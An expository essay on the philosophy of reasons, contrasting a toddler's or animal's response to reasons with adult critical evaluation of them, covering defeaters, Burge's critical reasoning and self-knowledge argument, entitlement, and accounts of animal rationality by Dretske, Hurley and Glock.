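# Thinking and critical reasoning: responding to reasons without being able to evaluate them

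## What is the difference between responding to a reason and evaluating one?

Responding to a reason means forming, keeping or dropping a belief, or acting, because of something that supports doing so. Evaluating a reason means thinking about what that support is and how good it is. A toddler responds to reasons well before she can say what they were. Suppose she sees someone put a toy in a red box and comes to believe it is there. Later she looks inside, finds nothing, and believes instead that the toy is not there. If asked why she changed her mind, she may say something irrelevant or fail to understand the question. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) gives this example. Philosophers disagree about whether such a child has done something rational.

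In this debate, a "reason" is a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of a belief, an action or some other response. The phrase "counts in favour of" is T. M. Scanlon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. The fact that the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) treats "evidence" and "reason to believe" as more or less synonymous. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing evidence is. A detective would point to the bloodied knife, while some epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) would point to the detective's mental states, and others to the facts she knows. The toddler has evidence on all three accounts, because the box is empty, she sees that it is, and so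 she knows it is.

To believe something is to take it to be true. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz (2008), in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, a belief also differs from a guess or a hunch because it is essentially responsive to reasons, and in particular because people modify it upon "awareness that there are sufficient reasons against" it. This condition is hard to apply to the toddler, because she is certainly aware of the empty box, but it is much less clear that she is aware of it as a reason against anything.

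Inference is the step from things one already believes to a further belief. A child who knows that a toy is in one of two boxes, finds the first empty and looks in the second has probably made an inference. So has a child who meets several barking dogs and concludes that dogs bark. Melis and Blakey hold that a thinker can generalise in this way without having any thoughts about evidence.

To respond to a reason, a person must do or believe what it supports because of that reason. If the toddler had happened to forget about the toy just as she opened the lid, she would also have lost her belief, but not because the box was empty. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because a reputation for fairness is good for trade. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, uses this example to distinguish acting in accordance with a reason from responding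 to it. The shopkeeper does what fairness requires, but not because fairness requires it. Safaei also thinks that most children can respond to reasons even though they lack the concept of a normative reason and so cannot have beliefs about which reasons they have.

### What evaluating a reason adds

*Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) gives the example of Bill, who believes that the next railway strike will not go ahead. When asked why, he says he heard on BBC radio that the railway workers had won their demands. Bill does two things that the toddler gives no sign of doing. He recognizes the news as evidence, since he understands that it bears on the question and that the weather forecast does not. He also judges its strength, because he sees that the settlement makes a cancellation much more likely. Melis and Monsó take both features from the philosopher Christine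 Korsgaard.

Someone who can evaluate a reason as well as respond to it can also defend the belief based on it, or withdraw that belief. If Bill's belief rests on a broadcast, and a friend tells him it was a repeat from last year's dispute, he can see that he no longer has grounds for his belief. To do this he needs what philosophers call epistemic concepts, such as evidence, reliability and a good source. Melis and Blakey reserve the word "reflection" for this kind of thinking about one's own reasons or evidence. Tyler Burge uses "critical reasoning" for reasoning in which the thinker recognises reasons as reasons and can assess, criticise and defend them.

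Nobody checks every belief in this way, and even the philosophers who emphasize reflection most do not require it. Adults form most of their perceptual beliefs automatically. On this view, adults are distinctive because they could later identify the evidence for such a belief and assess it.

Children learn to evaluate reasons slowly, at least when researchers ask them to do it in words. Melis and Blakey review a hiding task in which Rohwer and colleagues (2012) asked children aged three to seven to justify their correct claims to know or not know something. Children under five properly justified their claims of knowledge 23.4% of the time, and children aged five to seven did so 85% of the time. The ability to explain why they did not know something came later. Children under six did this 21% of the time, and six- and seven-year-olds 81.3% of the time. In a 2021 study by Blakey and other colleagues,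 children had to explain how they had selected the information they needed for a task. About half of the five-year-olds gave a relevant explanation, but only about 15% gave a correct one. Because all of these tasks require speech, a four-year-old who fails them may still be able to tell good evidence from bad but not explain how.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about evidence

First-order evidence is about the world, while higher-order evidence is about how good other evidence is or how well someone has used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised aeroplane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude with a serious risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. Pilots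 who do such calculations at that height get them right only half the time. The gauges and maps are her first-order evidence. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, because it isn't evidence of how much fuel is in the tank but does give her reason to doubt her calculation. Tiredness and bias are more common reasons for the same kind of doubt.

Epistemologists call evidence that takes away the justification for a belief a defeater. They commonly distinguish two kinds, following John Pollock.

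An overriding defeater, which some writers call a "rebutting" defeater, is evidence that a belief is false. For example, a man believes there are tomatoes in his pantry because he remembers having them. When he comes home and finds none on the shelf, he has good reason to believe there are none in the pantry.

An undermining (or "undercutting") defeater is evidence that the support for a belief is bad, which does not itself show the belief to be false. A visitor to a city asks a passer-by the way to the post office and sets off as directed. A traffic warden then warns her that the passer-by is a pathological liar. The post office may still be where the passer-by said, but she no longer has good grounds for thinking so, and the sensible course is to suspend judgement until she can ask somebody else. Further evidence can defeat a defeater. If she learned that the warden had a grudge against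 the passer-by and had made the story up, her original grounds would be as good as before.

The two kinds of defeater seem to require different things of the thinker. The man at the pantry only has to look at the shelf. Like the toddler at her box, he need not consider what his evidence is, or whether a bare shelf is strong evidence that the tomatoes are missing. The visitor has to treat the passer-by's directions as evidence and judge that they are probably misleading. Bill did both when he answered a question, but the visitor can do them without saying anything. For this reason Melis has argued, with both Monsó and Blakey, that responding to this sort of defeater would be a sign of evaluation even in a creature that cannot talk.

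However, undermining defeaters do not correspond exactly to higher-order evidence. The epistemologist Richard Feldman compared cases like Aisha's with that of someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. That person can still think that a red appearance is usually good evidence of a red wall, and that she responded to it properly before she knew about the lamp. Aisha cannot think the same about her evidence, because she has to doubt whether her instruments ever supported her conclusion. Melis and Monsó restrict their claim to undermining defeaters with evaluative content, such as the thought that a source is unreliable. The restriction matters because their argument depends on the thought about reliability.

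### Careful, conscious and efficient behaviour

Evaluating a reason is easily confused with thinking slowly and carefully. Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish quick, automatic judgements from slow, effortful ones that rely on working memory. Psychologists often measure people's readiness to think again with short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, used this one: if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? The answer that comes to mind is first, but the correct answer is second.

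A person can work out the right answer by reasoning that whoever is just behind the second runner is third, and that a third runner who overtakes the second becomes second. Melis and Blakey point out that all of this reasoning concerns runners. The solver never has to ask whether her evidence supports "second" better than "first". She has reasoned carefully and made an inference, but she has not evaluated a reason in the sense at issue, even though the test has "reflection" in its name. (Psychologists also dispute how far the original version of the test measures second thoughts rather than skill with numbers.) A person can also evaluate a reason without reasoning carefully, as when someone hears a notorious liar begin a story and at once dismisses it as worthless evidence.

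The distinction between responding to a reason and evaluating one also differs from the one between unconscious and conscious thought. Someone can be conscious of a fact without evaluating it as a reason. The toddler consciously sees that the box is empty, and may be upset about it, but she may lack the further thought that its emptiness is evidence. Adults often respond to reasons without conscious deliberation while keeping the ability to evaluate them. Raz describes how people learn from experience to recognise and respond to reasons instinctively, while remaining able to use their rational powers to correct mistakes.

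Biologists and economists use "rational" in another way, for behaviour that achieves a goal efficiently. Starlings, for example, can look for food by walking, which uses little energy and yields little food, or by flying, which uses more and yields more. In *To walk or to fly?*, Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001) fixed the amount of flying needed for one food reward at 11 values. For each, they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference between the two. These points of indifference fitted the hypothesis that starlings maximise net energy gain over time, and fitted two rival measures less well. None of the measures explained why the birds spent much of the available time not foraging.

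Choosing the most effective means to a goal in this way is called economic rationality. Melis and Monsó object that this standard is too easy to meet for the purposes of this debate. An addict who finds the surest way to the largest dose meets it, and one could assess even a digestive system by it. Biological rationality narrows the goal to survival and reproduction, which excludes the addict but includes every successful plant. Starlings may well respond to reasons too, but we can't tell from the energy figures alone. Raz similarly observes that being hungry is a reason to eat, and that hunger reliably gets animals to eat whether or not they have any rational powers.

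### Personal and subpersonal explanation

The debate therefore needs a notion of rationality that applies to what the thinker herself does. Philosophers identify this by distinguishing personal from subpersonal explanations. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson traces the terms to Daniel Dennett, who introduced them in 1969. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view is that the two kinds of explanation explain the same mind at different levels.

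Melis and Monsó use the example of someone catching a ball to distinguish three kinds of explanation, all of which can be true of the same catch. A personal explanation cites her perceptions and desires, such as that she put out her hand because she saw the ball coming and wanted to catch it. A subpersonal explanation describes how each muscle contracted, and it can be complete without mentioning anything she saw or wanted. What Melis and Monsó call a supra-personal explanation looks beyond the individual, in this case to the natural selection that gave her ancestors the capacity to move like this.

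We can also explain the toddler's change of belief by describing her retina and visual cortex, or the evolution of memory in primates. Both explanations are compatible with the everyday one, that she stopped believing the toy was in the box because she saw that the box was empty. "Personal" explanations like this one can apply to children and other animals, and Melis and Monsó use the word for gazelles at a waterhole. The argument is about whether such an explanation, when it is true of a creature that cannot examine its reasons, describes a rational response.

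Reflectivists say that only a being able to examine its reasons can believe or act rationally. On the continuity view, the toddler's response to the empty box is already rational, and the ability to evaluate reasons develops from responses like hers.

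## What is critical reasoning, and why did Burge separate it from other reasoning?

The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that small children and many other animals can reason, but that they cannot reason critically, as adults can. Critical reasoning, as he defines it, depends on "an appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such". He drew the distinction in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), a paper about how people know their own beliefs and intentions.

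"As such" means that a critical reasoner thinks of her reasons as reasons, so she can check them, weigh them against each other or look for better ones. The toddler need not think of the empty box as a reason for anything. Burge holds that critical reasoning takes a second-order ability to think about thoughts and about which of them support which.

All reasoning requires some capacity to respond to reasons, as Sorgiovanni (2019) explains in *The Agential Point of View*. A reasoner who has only that capacity "reasons blind", in Burge's phrase, because she does not appreciate her reasons as reasons. Burge says that animals and small children reason this way. Such reasoning can still be good. If a child finds one box empty and infers that the toy is in the other, being able to explain her inference would not make it more valid. Burge describes reflection as adding a rational element to reasoning,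 which Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, takes to imply that creatures who cannot reflect still reason.

Burge separated critical reasoning from other reasoning because of two long-standing interests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, the overriding aim of his career has been to understand how human minds resemble those of other animals and how they differ. He has also argued against what he calls hyper-intellectualisation, which makes ordinary mental achievements depend on sophisticated ones. For example, if knowing something requires being able to give reasons for it, then young children and the higher animals know nothing. Some philosophers accept this result, as Endre Begby notes in his review of *Cognition through Understanding* (2013), a collection of Burge's essays. Burge rejects it, partly because he thinks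 psychologists have shown that many animals and infants have thoughts they cannot reflect on.

Burge also requires a critical reasoner to assess her own reasoning. A teacher might mark other people's arguments flawlessly but have no inclination to ask whether her marking rests on good principles. Burge would not count her as a critical reasoner. Every assessment commits the assessor to something, if only to a view about what follows from what, and a critical reasoner is ready to assess those commitments too.

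### Entitlement and justification

Burge holds that a reasoner can have a right to her beliefs even if she cannot assess her reasons. His view relies on a distinction between two kinds of "warrant", his word for whatever gives someone an epistemic right to a belief. A justification is a warrant that consists at least partly in having a reason. An entitlement is a warrant that does not consist in having a reason, and the person who has it need not understand it or be able to find out about it. Burge introduced the distinction in "Content Preservation" (1993), where he wrote that people are entitled to rely on perception, memory, deductive and inductive reasoning and the word of others, other things being equal.

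Each kind of entitlement works differently. For perceptual beliefs, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions. The belief must come from a natural perceptual competence that is working properly. It must be of a type that is reliable in the kind of environment that helped make the person's perceptual states what they are. And it must take its content from perceptual states that are reliably accurate.

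The toddler's belief that the box is empty can meet all three conditions, although she has never heard of them. If a conjuror had hidden the toy behind a mirror inside the box, her eyes would still be working normally, and she would still be entitled to her belief even though it was false. People are also entitled to rely on inference, so she keeps her warrant when she concludes that the toy must be somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* cites unreflective believers like her as a main motivation for theories of this sort.

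Burge's distinction between entitlement and justification does not separate children and animals from adults. Adults depend on entitlement for most of what they perceive and remember, and in his view a person is also entitled to any belief she can justify. Begby describes justification as the status a person has when she can cite good reasons, but Burge wrote that his notion "does not require reflection or understanding", and he thinks that some nonhuman animals probably have reasons for some of their perceptual beliefs. So a creature can have a justification without being able to evaluate its reasons. Critical reasoning also requires thinking about those reasons.

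The epistemologist Albert Casullo objects that Burge's distinction between entitlement and justification depends on an unusually strong notion of possessing a reason. He also finds Burge inconsistent about testimony, because Burge calls our warrant an entitlement but explains it in a way that seems to make it a justification. The passage about animals is the best reply to the first objection, since a dog that has a reason for its belief does not possess that reason in any demanding sense. On testimony, a defender of Burge can reply that philosophers use his principles to explain why listeners have a warrant, but listeners need not reason from those principles themselves.

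### From critical reasoning to self-knowledge

In his 1996 paper, Burge argues that because people reason critically, they must have a special kind of knowledge of their own attitudes, such as their beliefs and intentions. This is a transcendental argument, which starts from something people evidently do and infers what must be true for them to be able to do it.

Burge starts from the premise that people sometimes reason critically, which he apparently regards as beyond dispute. To do so, they have to make judgements about their own attitudes. A juror who asks herself whether she should keep believing that the defendant is guilty has to identify that belief and what she bases it on.

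Next, Burge argues that the juror's judgements about her own attitudes must be warranted. If she had no warrant for any judgement about what she believed or why, following her verdicts on those beliefs would not make her more reasonable. But reviewing their reasons does make people more reasonable, at least some of the time, so Burge concludes that they are entitled to the judgements on which the review depends. By similar reasoning, those judgements must normally be true, because a person who kept misidentifying her own beliefs could not guide them by reflection, however sensible her verdicts were.

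Brie Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, reconstructs the argument in terms of obligation. Rational agents ought to satisfy certain norms, such as that their beliefs should conform to the evidence. Satisfying some of these norms requires critical reasoning about one's attitudes, which requires knowing what they are. Since people can be obliged to do only what they can do, rational agents must be able to know their own attitudes.

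The argument so far does not settle how critical reasoners know their own attitudes. David Armstrong thought that in introspection the brain scans itself. Gertler points out that Armstrong could accept the argument and add that a creature counts as rational only if its scanner works. Burge therefore needs a further step to show that the warrant for self-knowledge differs from the warrant for observation. The juror's case, which develops one of Burge's examples, shows how this step works.

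Suppose someone believes a defendant is guilty because two witnesses placed him at the scene. As she goes over the testimony, she realises that the second witness was only repeating what the first had told him, and that the first was hesitant. She has counted one weak report as two. This discovery is an undermining defeater, not an overriding one, because it weakens her grounds without showing that the defendant is innocent. She concludes that her belief is badly supported. According to Burge, it normally follows at once that it is reasonable for her to give up the belief or look for new grounds. She needs no further premise to connect this judgement with the belief, because both are her own.

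Now suppose she reviews another juror's belief. He has told her that the two witnesses convinced him, and she reasonably concludes that he ought to think again as well. In fact a fingerprint convinced him, and he had not wanted to explain why. Her conclusion does not give him a reason to change his mind, because it would do so only if she were right about what he believed and why. She got that wrong without being careless.

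If people knew their own beliefs only by observation, each person would be related to herself as the first juror is to the second. She could reasonably conclude that she ought to drop a belief, yet be wrong about whether she held it. Burge calls the standpoint from which someone assesses her attitudes the reviewing perspective, and the standpoint of the attitudes themselves the reviewed perspective. In critical reasoning, he says, an "immediate rationally necessary connection" links the two. Observation cannot supply such a connection because it always leaves room for what he calls brute error, a mistake that involves no malfunction or misuse of one's abilities. The toddler fooled by the mirror makes a brute error. Burge accepts that people make mistakes about their own minds, but he thinks that in the central cases they do so only when something has gone wrong in their own thinking.

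Sorgiovanni defends this step but thinks it needs some repair. Someone might notice from his own behaviour that he believes a friend has wronged him, fail to think of anything the friend has done, and conclude that the belief is unreasonable. He seems to be reasoning critically even though he discovered the belief by observation. So critical reasoning about oneself cannot always require an immediate connection. Sorgiovanni suggests that the connection follows instead from a norm of critical reasoning, roughly that if you reasonably judge that it is reasonable for you to believe something, you ought to believe it. People seem to recognise such a norm when they criticise each other. If someone concludes that a belief of his is groundless but keeps holding it without explanation, others call him unreasonable on that basis alone. Sorgiovanni thinks the norm applies only where the reviewer and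 the belief under review share a single point of view, which observation alone could not guarantee.

Gertler accepts that reasoning critically differs importantly from watching one's own mind, but denies that the difference has to do with how people know their attitudes. She compares two jurors who both realise that the evidence of guilt is weak. The first immediately stops believing that the defendant is guilty. The second finds that he still believes it, and gets rid of the belief by repeatedly imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. Burge would say that the second juror is not reasoning critically. Gertler agrees, but explains the difference by whether a person can act directly on a reason.

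Gertler supports this with the case of Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. To bend the elbow of his new prosthetic arm, he had to think about contracting a biceps he no longer had. If a commanding officer had walked in, he could have saluted only by doing this, whereas before his injury he would simply have saluted. Someone who knows her belief by observation might still be able to revise it as directly as he once raised his arm. Gertler holds that a direct causal link between realising that a belief is poorly supported and giving it up can be a rational relation, because it satisfies the norm that beliefs should conform to the evidence.

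Sorgiovanni replies that this makes the link between a thinker's verdict on a belief and the belief itself direct, but not necessary. A juror who knew her beliefs only by observation might be wrong to think that she believed the defendant guilty, and her verdict on that belief would then have no bearing on what she actually believed. Gertler can accept this, since she never claimed that the link was guaranteed. Their disagreement is therefore about whether two perspectives can belong to one point of view if the thinker can be blamelessly wrong about what she believes. Burge's position is easier to accept for the belief than for its grounds. It is hard to see how the juror could be mistaken in thinking that she believes the defendant guilty unless something had gone wrong with her, but she might innocently fail to notice how much his manner in the dock had influenced her.

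### The concept expressed by "I"

In "Reason and the First Person" (1998), Burge argued that nobody can fully understand what a reason is without the first-person concept, which English speakers express with "I". The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg had doubted whether Descartes could infer the existence of a thinker from the existence of thinking. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's answer starts from the fact that reasons are not only a basis for evaluating attitudes, but also call for someone to keep or change them, sometimes immediately.

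A being might be able to assess beliefs but not to think of any of them as its own. It could judge that a certain belief about the defendant was badly supported, but it could not tell from this whether it should give the belief up or could only criticise it as someone else's. To know that, it would need the thought "this belief is mine". Burge concludes that a being without the first-person concept could not fully understand reasons or reasoning, and so would fall short of full rational agency, though it could still reason blindly. He even allows that a dog can use a simpler marker of its own perspective to remember where its own bone is, and not just where a bone is.

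*Deliberation and the First Person* accepts this view for action but rejects it for belief, following Bernard Williams in holding that only practical reasoning requires the first-person concept. This position has some plausibility. Whether the defendant committed the crime is the same question for every juror, and a juror can answer it by thinking about the witnesses, without thinking about herself. The visitor in the last section who learned that her directions came from a liar could also have thought only about the liar. Much evaluation, including some evaluation of the quality of evidence, may therefore not require the first-person concept.

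Burge's best answer is that critical reasoning must extend to the reasoner's own commitments. The visitor may never think about her beliefs while working out whom to trust. But if she could not recognise that she herself had relied on the liar, she could not ask which of her other beliefs to reconsider. This answer protects Burge's claim about full rational agency, but it also means that a creature could do more than reason blindly without meeting all of his conditions.

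### Where the warrant comes from

Several critics accept that people know their own attitudes but doubt that critical reasoning explains how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Christopher Peacocke (1996) instead explained the entitlement to self-knowledge by "conceptual redeployment". Someone who judges that she believes water is wet reuses the concepts that make up the belief when she thinks about it. Peacocke also holds that conscious attitudes help to explain self-knowledge, a view that the lecture notes *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* discuss. On this account, when the juror consciously judges that the defendant is guilty, that judgement helps to explain how she knows what she thinks.

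If critical reasoning requires self-knowledge, then critical reasoners have self-knowledge, but this doesn't explain what gives it to them. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* attributes to Burge the principle that if a person must have a certain belief in order to be a critical reasoner, she is thereby warranted in having it. The paper objects that Burge's principles would also give people privileged access to facts about the external world, which nobody should be able to learn by reflection alone. In his thesis, Sorgiovanni adds that Burge's account is circular, because people count as critical reasoners only if they are entitled to judgements about their attitudes, and they are entitled to those judgements only because they operate as critical reasoners.

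One reply is that Burge does not derive warrant from need alone. As Gertler reads him, a person is entitled to a judgement only if it is both reliable and permissible, and its role in critical reasoning accounts only for the permissibility. In lectures published in 2011, Burge supplied more of the missing explanation by arguing that certain psychological powers make self-knowledge immune to brute error. One of these is a kind of memory that only preserves a thought, together with its warrant, so that the thinker can use it again. He now says that the role of self-knowledge in critical reasoning is only one part of our entitlement to it. He thereby concedes a point to his critics, but keeps his account of what critical reasoning requires. His revised view is also closer to Peacocke's, and has the advantage of covering beliefs that a person holds but isn't consciously thinking about.

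### Can self-knowledge detect bad reasoning?

Some objections depend on another of Burge's ideas, anti-individualism, the view that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings. Philosophers illustrate it with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. Someone who grew up there would use the word "water" to express thoughts about that substance, not about water. Suppose someone moves an earthling to Twin Earth without her knowledge. After she has lived there long enough, her word "water" comes to express thoughts about the local liquid, and she notices no change.

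In 2004, Jessica Brown, who had written about Burge's notion in *Critical Reasoning, Understanding and Self-Knowledge* (2000), raised an objection based on such cases. Knowledge seems to require being able to tell things apart. If Sally cannot tell a Mercedes from a BMW, she does not know that Jane drives a Mercedes, even if she is right. The traveller cannot tell by reflection whether she is thinking about water or the other liquid, so she seems not to know which thought she is having.

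Burge replies that people do not identify their thoughts by comparing them with alternatives. When the traveller judges that she is thinking that water is wet, her judgement contains the thought it is about. Her surroundings therefore affect both in the same way, and the judgement cannot be about a different thought from the one she is having. On this view, she knows what she is thinking even though she does not know which planet she is on. Sorgiovanni thinks Burge is right to reject the requirement, and adds that one can reject it without accepting that the warrant comes from critical reasoning.

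This reply may make self-knowledge too easy to be of much use. A judgement such as "I am now thinking that water is wet" is self-verifying, because thinking it is enough to make it true. But the thinker learns nothing from it about whether her reasoning is any good. Paul Boghossian made the point with an opera fan called Peter, whose case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*. Peter once saw Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo. Later he moves to Twin Earth without noticing and hears Pavarotti's double sing. He remembers that Pavarotti once swam in the lake, believes that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti, and concludes that this singer once swam there. If the name refers to the original singer in his memory and to the double in his belief about yesterday, the argument is invalid, and Peter could examine every step without finding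 the fault.

Burge and others reply that the name now refers to the double throughout Peter's argument, so the argument is valid and his mistake is a false memory. Ted Parent responds instead that Peter tacitly assumes the two men are the same, and that a rational person can reason from a false assumption without knowing it. On either account, Peter's error is about the world rather than logic, and he can't discover it by reflection alone. But Burge never claimed that critical reasoning would reveal every fault, and a case that requires a secret trip to another planet does not show that critical reasoning usually fails.

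The complaint about thinness is stronger in the ordinary case of the juror. She can verify the thought "I hereby judge that he is guilty" just by thinking it. But the fault lay in the two witnesses, and to find it she had to know that her belief rested on their testimony, which is not a self-verifying judgement. Burge had seen that self-verifying judgements were only a special case, and in 1996 he extended the account to judgements that can be false. So the self-knowledge that is most useful in critical reasoning is also the kind he has the most difficulty protecting from error.

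### Byrd's doubts about control

In *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd questions whether reflection gives people the rational control that Burge's argument requires. Conscious reflection often makes people feel in control of their reasoning, but they can feel this way without having any control, and they reason badly about politics while feeling it. Byrd also doubts that reflective reasoning is generally more rational than unreflective reasoning. He suggests that if reflection only makes rational improvement possible, Burge has shown only that self-knowledge is possible.

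Burge can concede much of this. His argument requires that reviewing one's reasons sometimes makes one more reasonable, and the juror who drops her belief because she found a fault in the testimony seems to be an example, whatever she feels while doing it. The argument doesn't depend on reflection being better on average, a claim that Hilary Kornblith and others attack. Even the weaker conclusion about possibility is close to what Burge wanted, since Byrd himself describes the paper as an argument from a capacity for critical reasoning to a capacity for self-knowledge. To reject the argument's first premise, a critic would have to maintain that people never improve their beliefs by examining their reasons.

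Byrd's other main objection is that a thinker's relation to her own attitudes could not be immediate. He doubts that any reasoning is immediate in any sense, because other processes can influence every process in the brain. This objection confuses two levels of explanation. Much may happen in the juror's brain between her noticing that the second witness was repeating the first and her ceasing to believe in the defendant's guilt. Burge claims that she needs no further reason in between, and neuroscientists could describe every intermediate process without finding a premise that she had left out.

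## What separates responding to a reason from merely being caused to behave well?

When a room gets cold, a thermostat turns on the heating, which is what a person who wanted to be warm would do. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett shows how easily we can describe this behaviour in psychological terms, by saying that the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer and closes a switch because it "thinks" that doing so will warm the room. But a thermostat does not respond to reasons, even in the "blind" way that Burge attributes to animals and small children, so a blind reasoner must have something that a thermostat lacks.

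Bennett suggests in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that people should speak of thoughts and wants only when doing so unifies events that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat's switch always closes in the same physical way, so mentioning its wants adds nothing. A dog that wants a bone may dig, whine at a door or knock over a bin, and only its wanting the bone connects these actions. Bennett accepts that this difference is a matter of degree.

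Some animal behaviour is almost as rigid as the thermostat's. Niederl's *Practical Animal Reasoning* (2021) repeats, with some caution, the example of leopard frogs, which snap their tongues at any black spot they see, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not they are hungry. Rats are harder to classify. A hungry rat learns to approach the place where food usually arrives, and it can also learn to press a lever for food. Both habits look sensible, but Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes experiments that distinguish them. The rat keeps approaching the place even when doing so cancels the food, but it presses the lever less when pressing no longer delivers food.

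### Dretske and the content of a state

Fred Dretske (2006), in *Minimal Rationality*, holds that a creature acts for a reason when the content of its thought explains what it does, and not merely when the thought causes the behaviour. Dretske had earlier illustrated the difference with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Minimal rationality does not require the reasons to be good, or the creature to have reasoned its way to them.

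An engineer connected the metal strip in a thermostat to the switch because the strip carries information about the temperature. That information explains what the engineer did, so the reason is hers. In the frog, natural selection produced the connection. Frogs that snapped at dark spots left more offspring, which explains why such frogs exist, but this frog's own experience had no part in connecting the spot with the snap.

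Dretske thinks that learning makes the difference. Suppose a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. It then avoids butterflies that look like monarchs, including the viceroy, which in Dretske's story is edible. The sight of those markings now controls what the bird does because of what they indicated in its own past. The bird therefore has a reason to avoid the viceroy, even though it is wrong about that butterfly.

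This makes much depend on history. An exact copy of the bird, created a minute ago, would avoid the viceroy in the same way, and Dretske would have to deny that it did so for a reason. His condition may also be too easy to meet. Both of the rat's habits come from learning, so he could accept that the rat approaches the feeding place for a reason, though a bad one, even when approaching makes it lose the food. But a rat that cannot stop approaching seems to have a problem besides a bad reason.

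### Hurley's islands of practical rationality

According to Susan Hurley, the rat's approaching does not count as intentional because it does not depend on what approaching achieves. An intentional agent, in her sense, can pursue one end by different means and use one means for different ends, so what it perceives never determines its response by itself. She calls this "holism". She draws on the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1993), who count behaviour as intentional only if it changes both when the goal loses its value and when the behaviour stops leading to the goal.

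The frog's snap meets neither condition, if the story about it is true. Approach does not meet the second. Lever pressing meets the second but is slow to meet the first. When experimenters make sugar unpleasant by associating it with nausea, rats immediately approach it less, but they keep pressing the lever for it until they have encountered the sugar again. Hurley concludes that flexibility is not all or nothing.

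Hurley also thinks that an animal may be flexible only within one kind of situation. In her hypothetical example, a monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, treats A as dominant over C without having seen the two together. The same monkey might be unable to make the parallel inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. It would have reasons of its own on an "island of practical rationality", although it lacked the general concepts needed to use the same inference elsewhere.

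A chimpanzee called Sheba may be a real example. In Sarah Boysen's experiment, Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee then got that dish, and Sheba got the other. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already knew, Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number and so got the larger share. When the sweets came back, she pointed to the larger amount again.

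Hurley thinks it more likely that the numerals made the reason available to Sheba than that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. She cites a later study in which five chimpanzees chose between two numerals and also between a pile of sweets and a numeral. If self-control had been the problem, real sweets should have been especially tempting beside a numeral, but three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two did not, one because it always chose the sweets. With so few animals, the result only slightly favours Hurley's explanation, and she allows that different chimpanzees may need different explanations.

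Hurley thinks flexibility is still not enough, because a thermostat also does different things in different conditions to reach the same target. For her, an agent must also be able to make mistakes. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 25. Nothing in its workings settles whether it is pursuing 20 degrees badly or 25 degrees well. Hurley thinks two things together can settle such questions for an animal. One is internal complexity, such as an ability to simulate the results of different actions before choosing. The other is that evolution has given the animal's capacities functions, which they can fail to fulfil.

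Function alone cannot exclude the thermostat, since engineers give thermostats functions too. Hurley must therefore rely mostly on complexity, and she does not say how much is enough. She admits that she has no conclusive argument, but points out that philosophers who require concepts face the same difficulty. If a person makes such inferences about people but not about trees, it is unclear whether she has misapplied a general rule or correctly followed a narrower one. Saul Kripke showed how hard this kind of question is to answer, even about people who can talk.

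In a 2010 blog exchange, *On Reasons and Animals*, one contributor raises a different objection to the case of the monkey. He argues that the inference justifies nothing for the monkey, because the monkey cannot consider and assess a justification. On his view, people project their own standpoint onto the animal and speak metaphorically of its reasons. The other contributor replies with Burge's notion of entitlement, on which the monkey can have a warrant it does not understand. This answers the worry about warrant, but a creature could be entitled to a belief even if the supporting fact did not move it in the way a reason does.

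### Glock on acting in the light of facts

Glock (2019), in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, argues that higher animals act for reasons although they cannot reflect on them. In Niederl's reconstruction, Glock starts with two conditions for acting at all. The animal must be able to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as when a dog learns to relieve itself only outdoors. Its beliefs must also be separable from its desires. A frog does not meet this second condition because it has only what Ruth Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, a single state that both registers a spot and triggers a snap.

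Glock holds that an animal pursuing its own goal acts with an intention, and that acting with an intention is acting for a reason. He also holds that reasons are facts, not states of mind. On this view, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, not because she believes it is. So to be aware of a reason, an animal needs to be aware of its surroundings, but it doesn't need to know anything about its own mind or have the concept of a reason.

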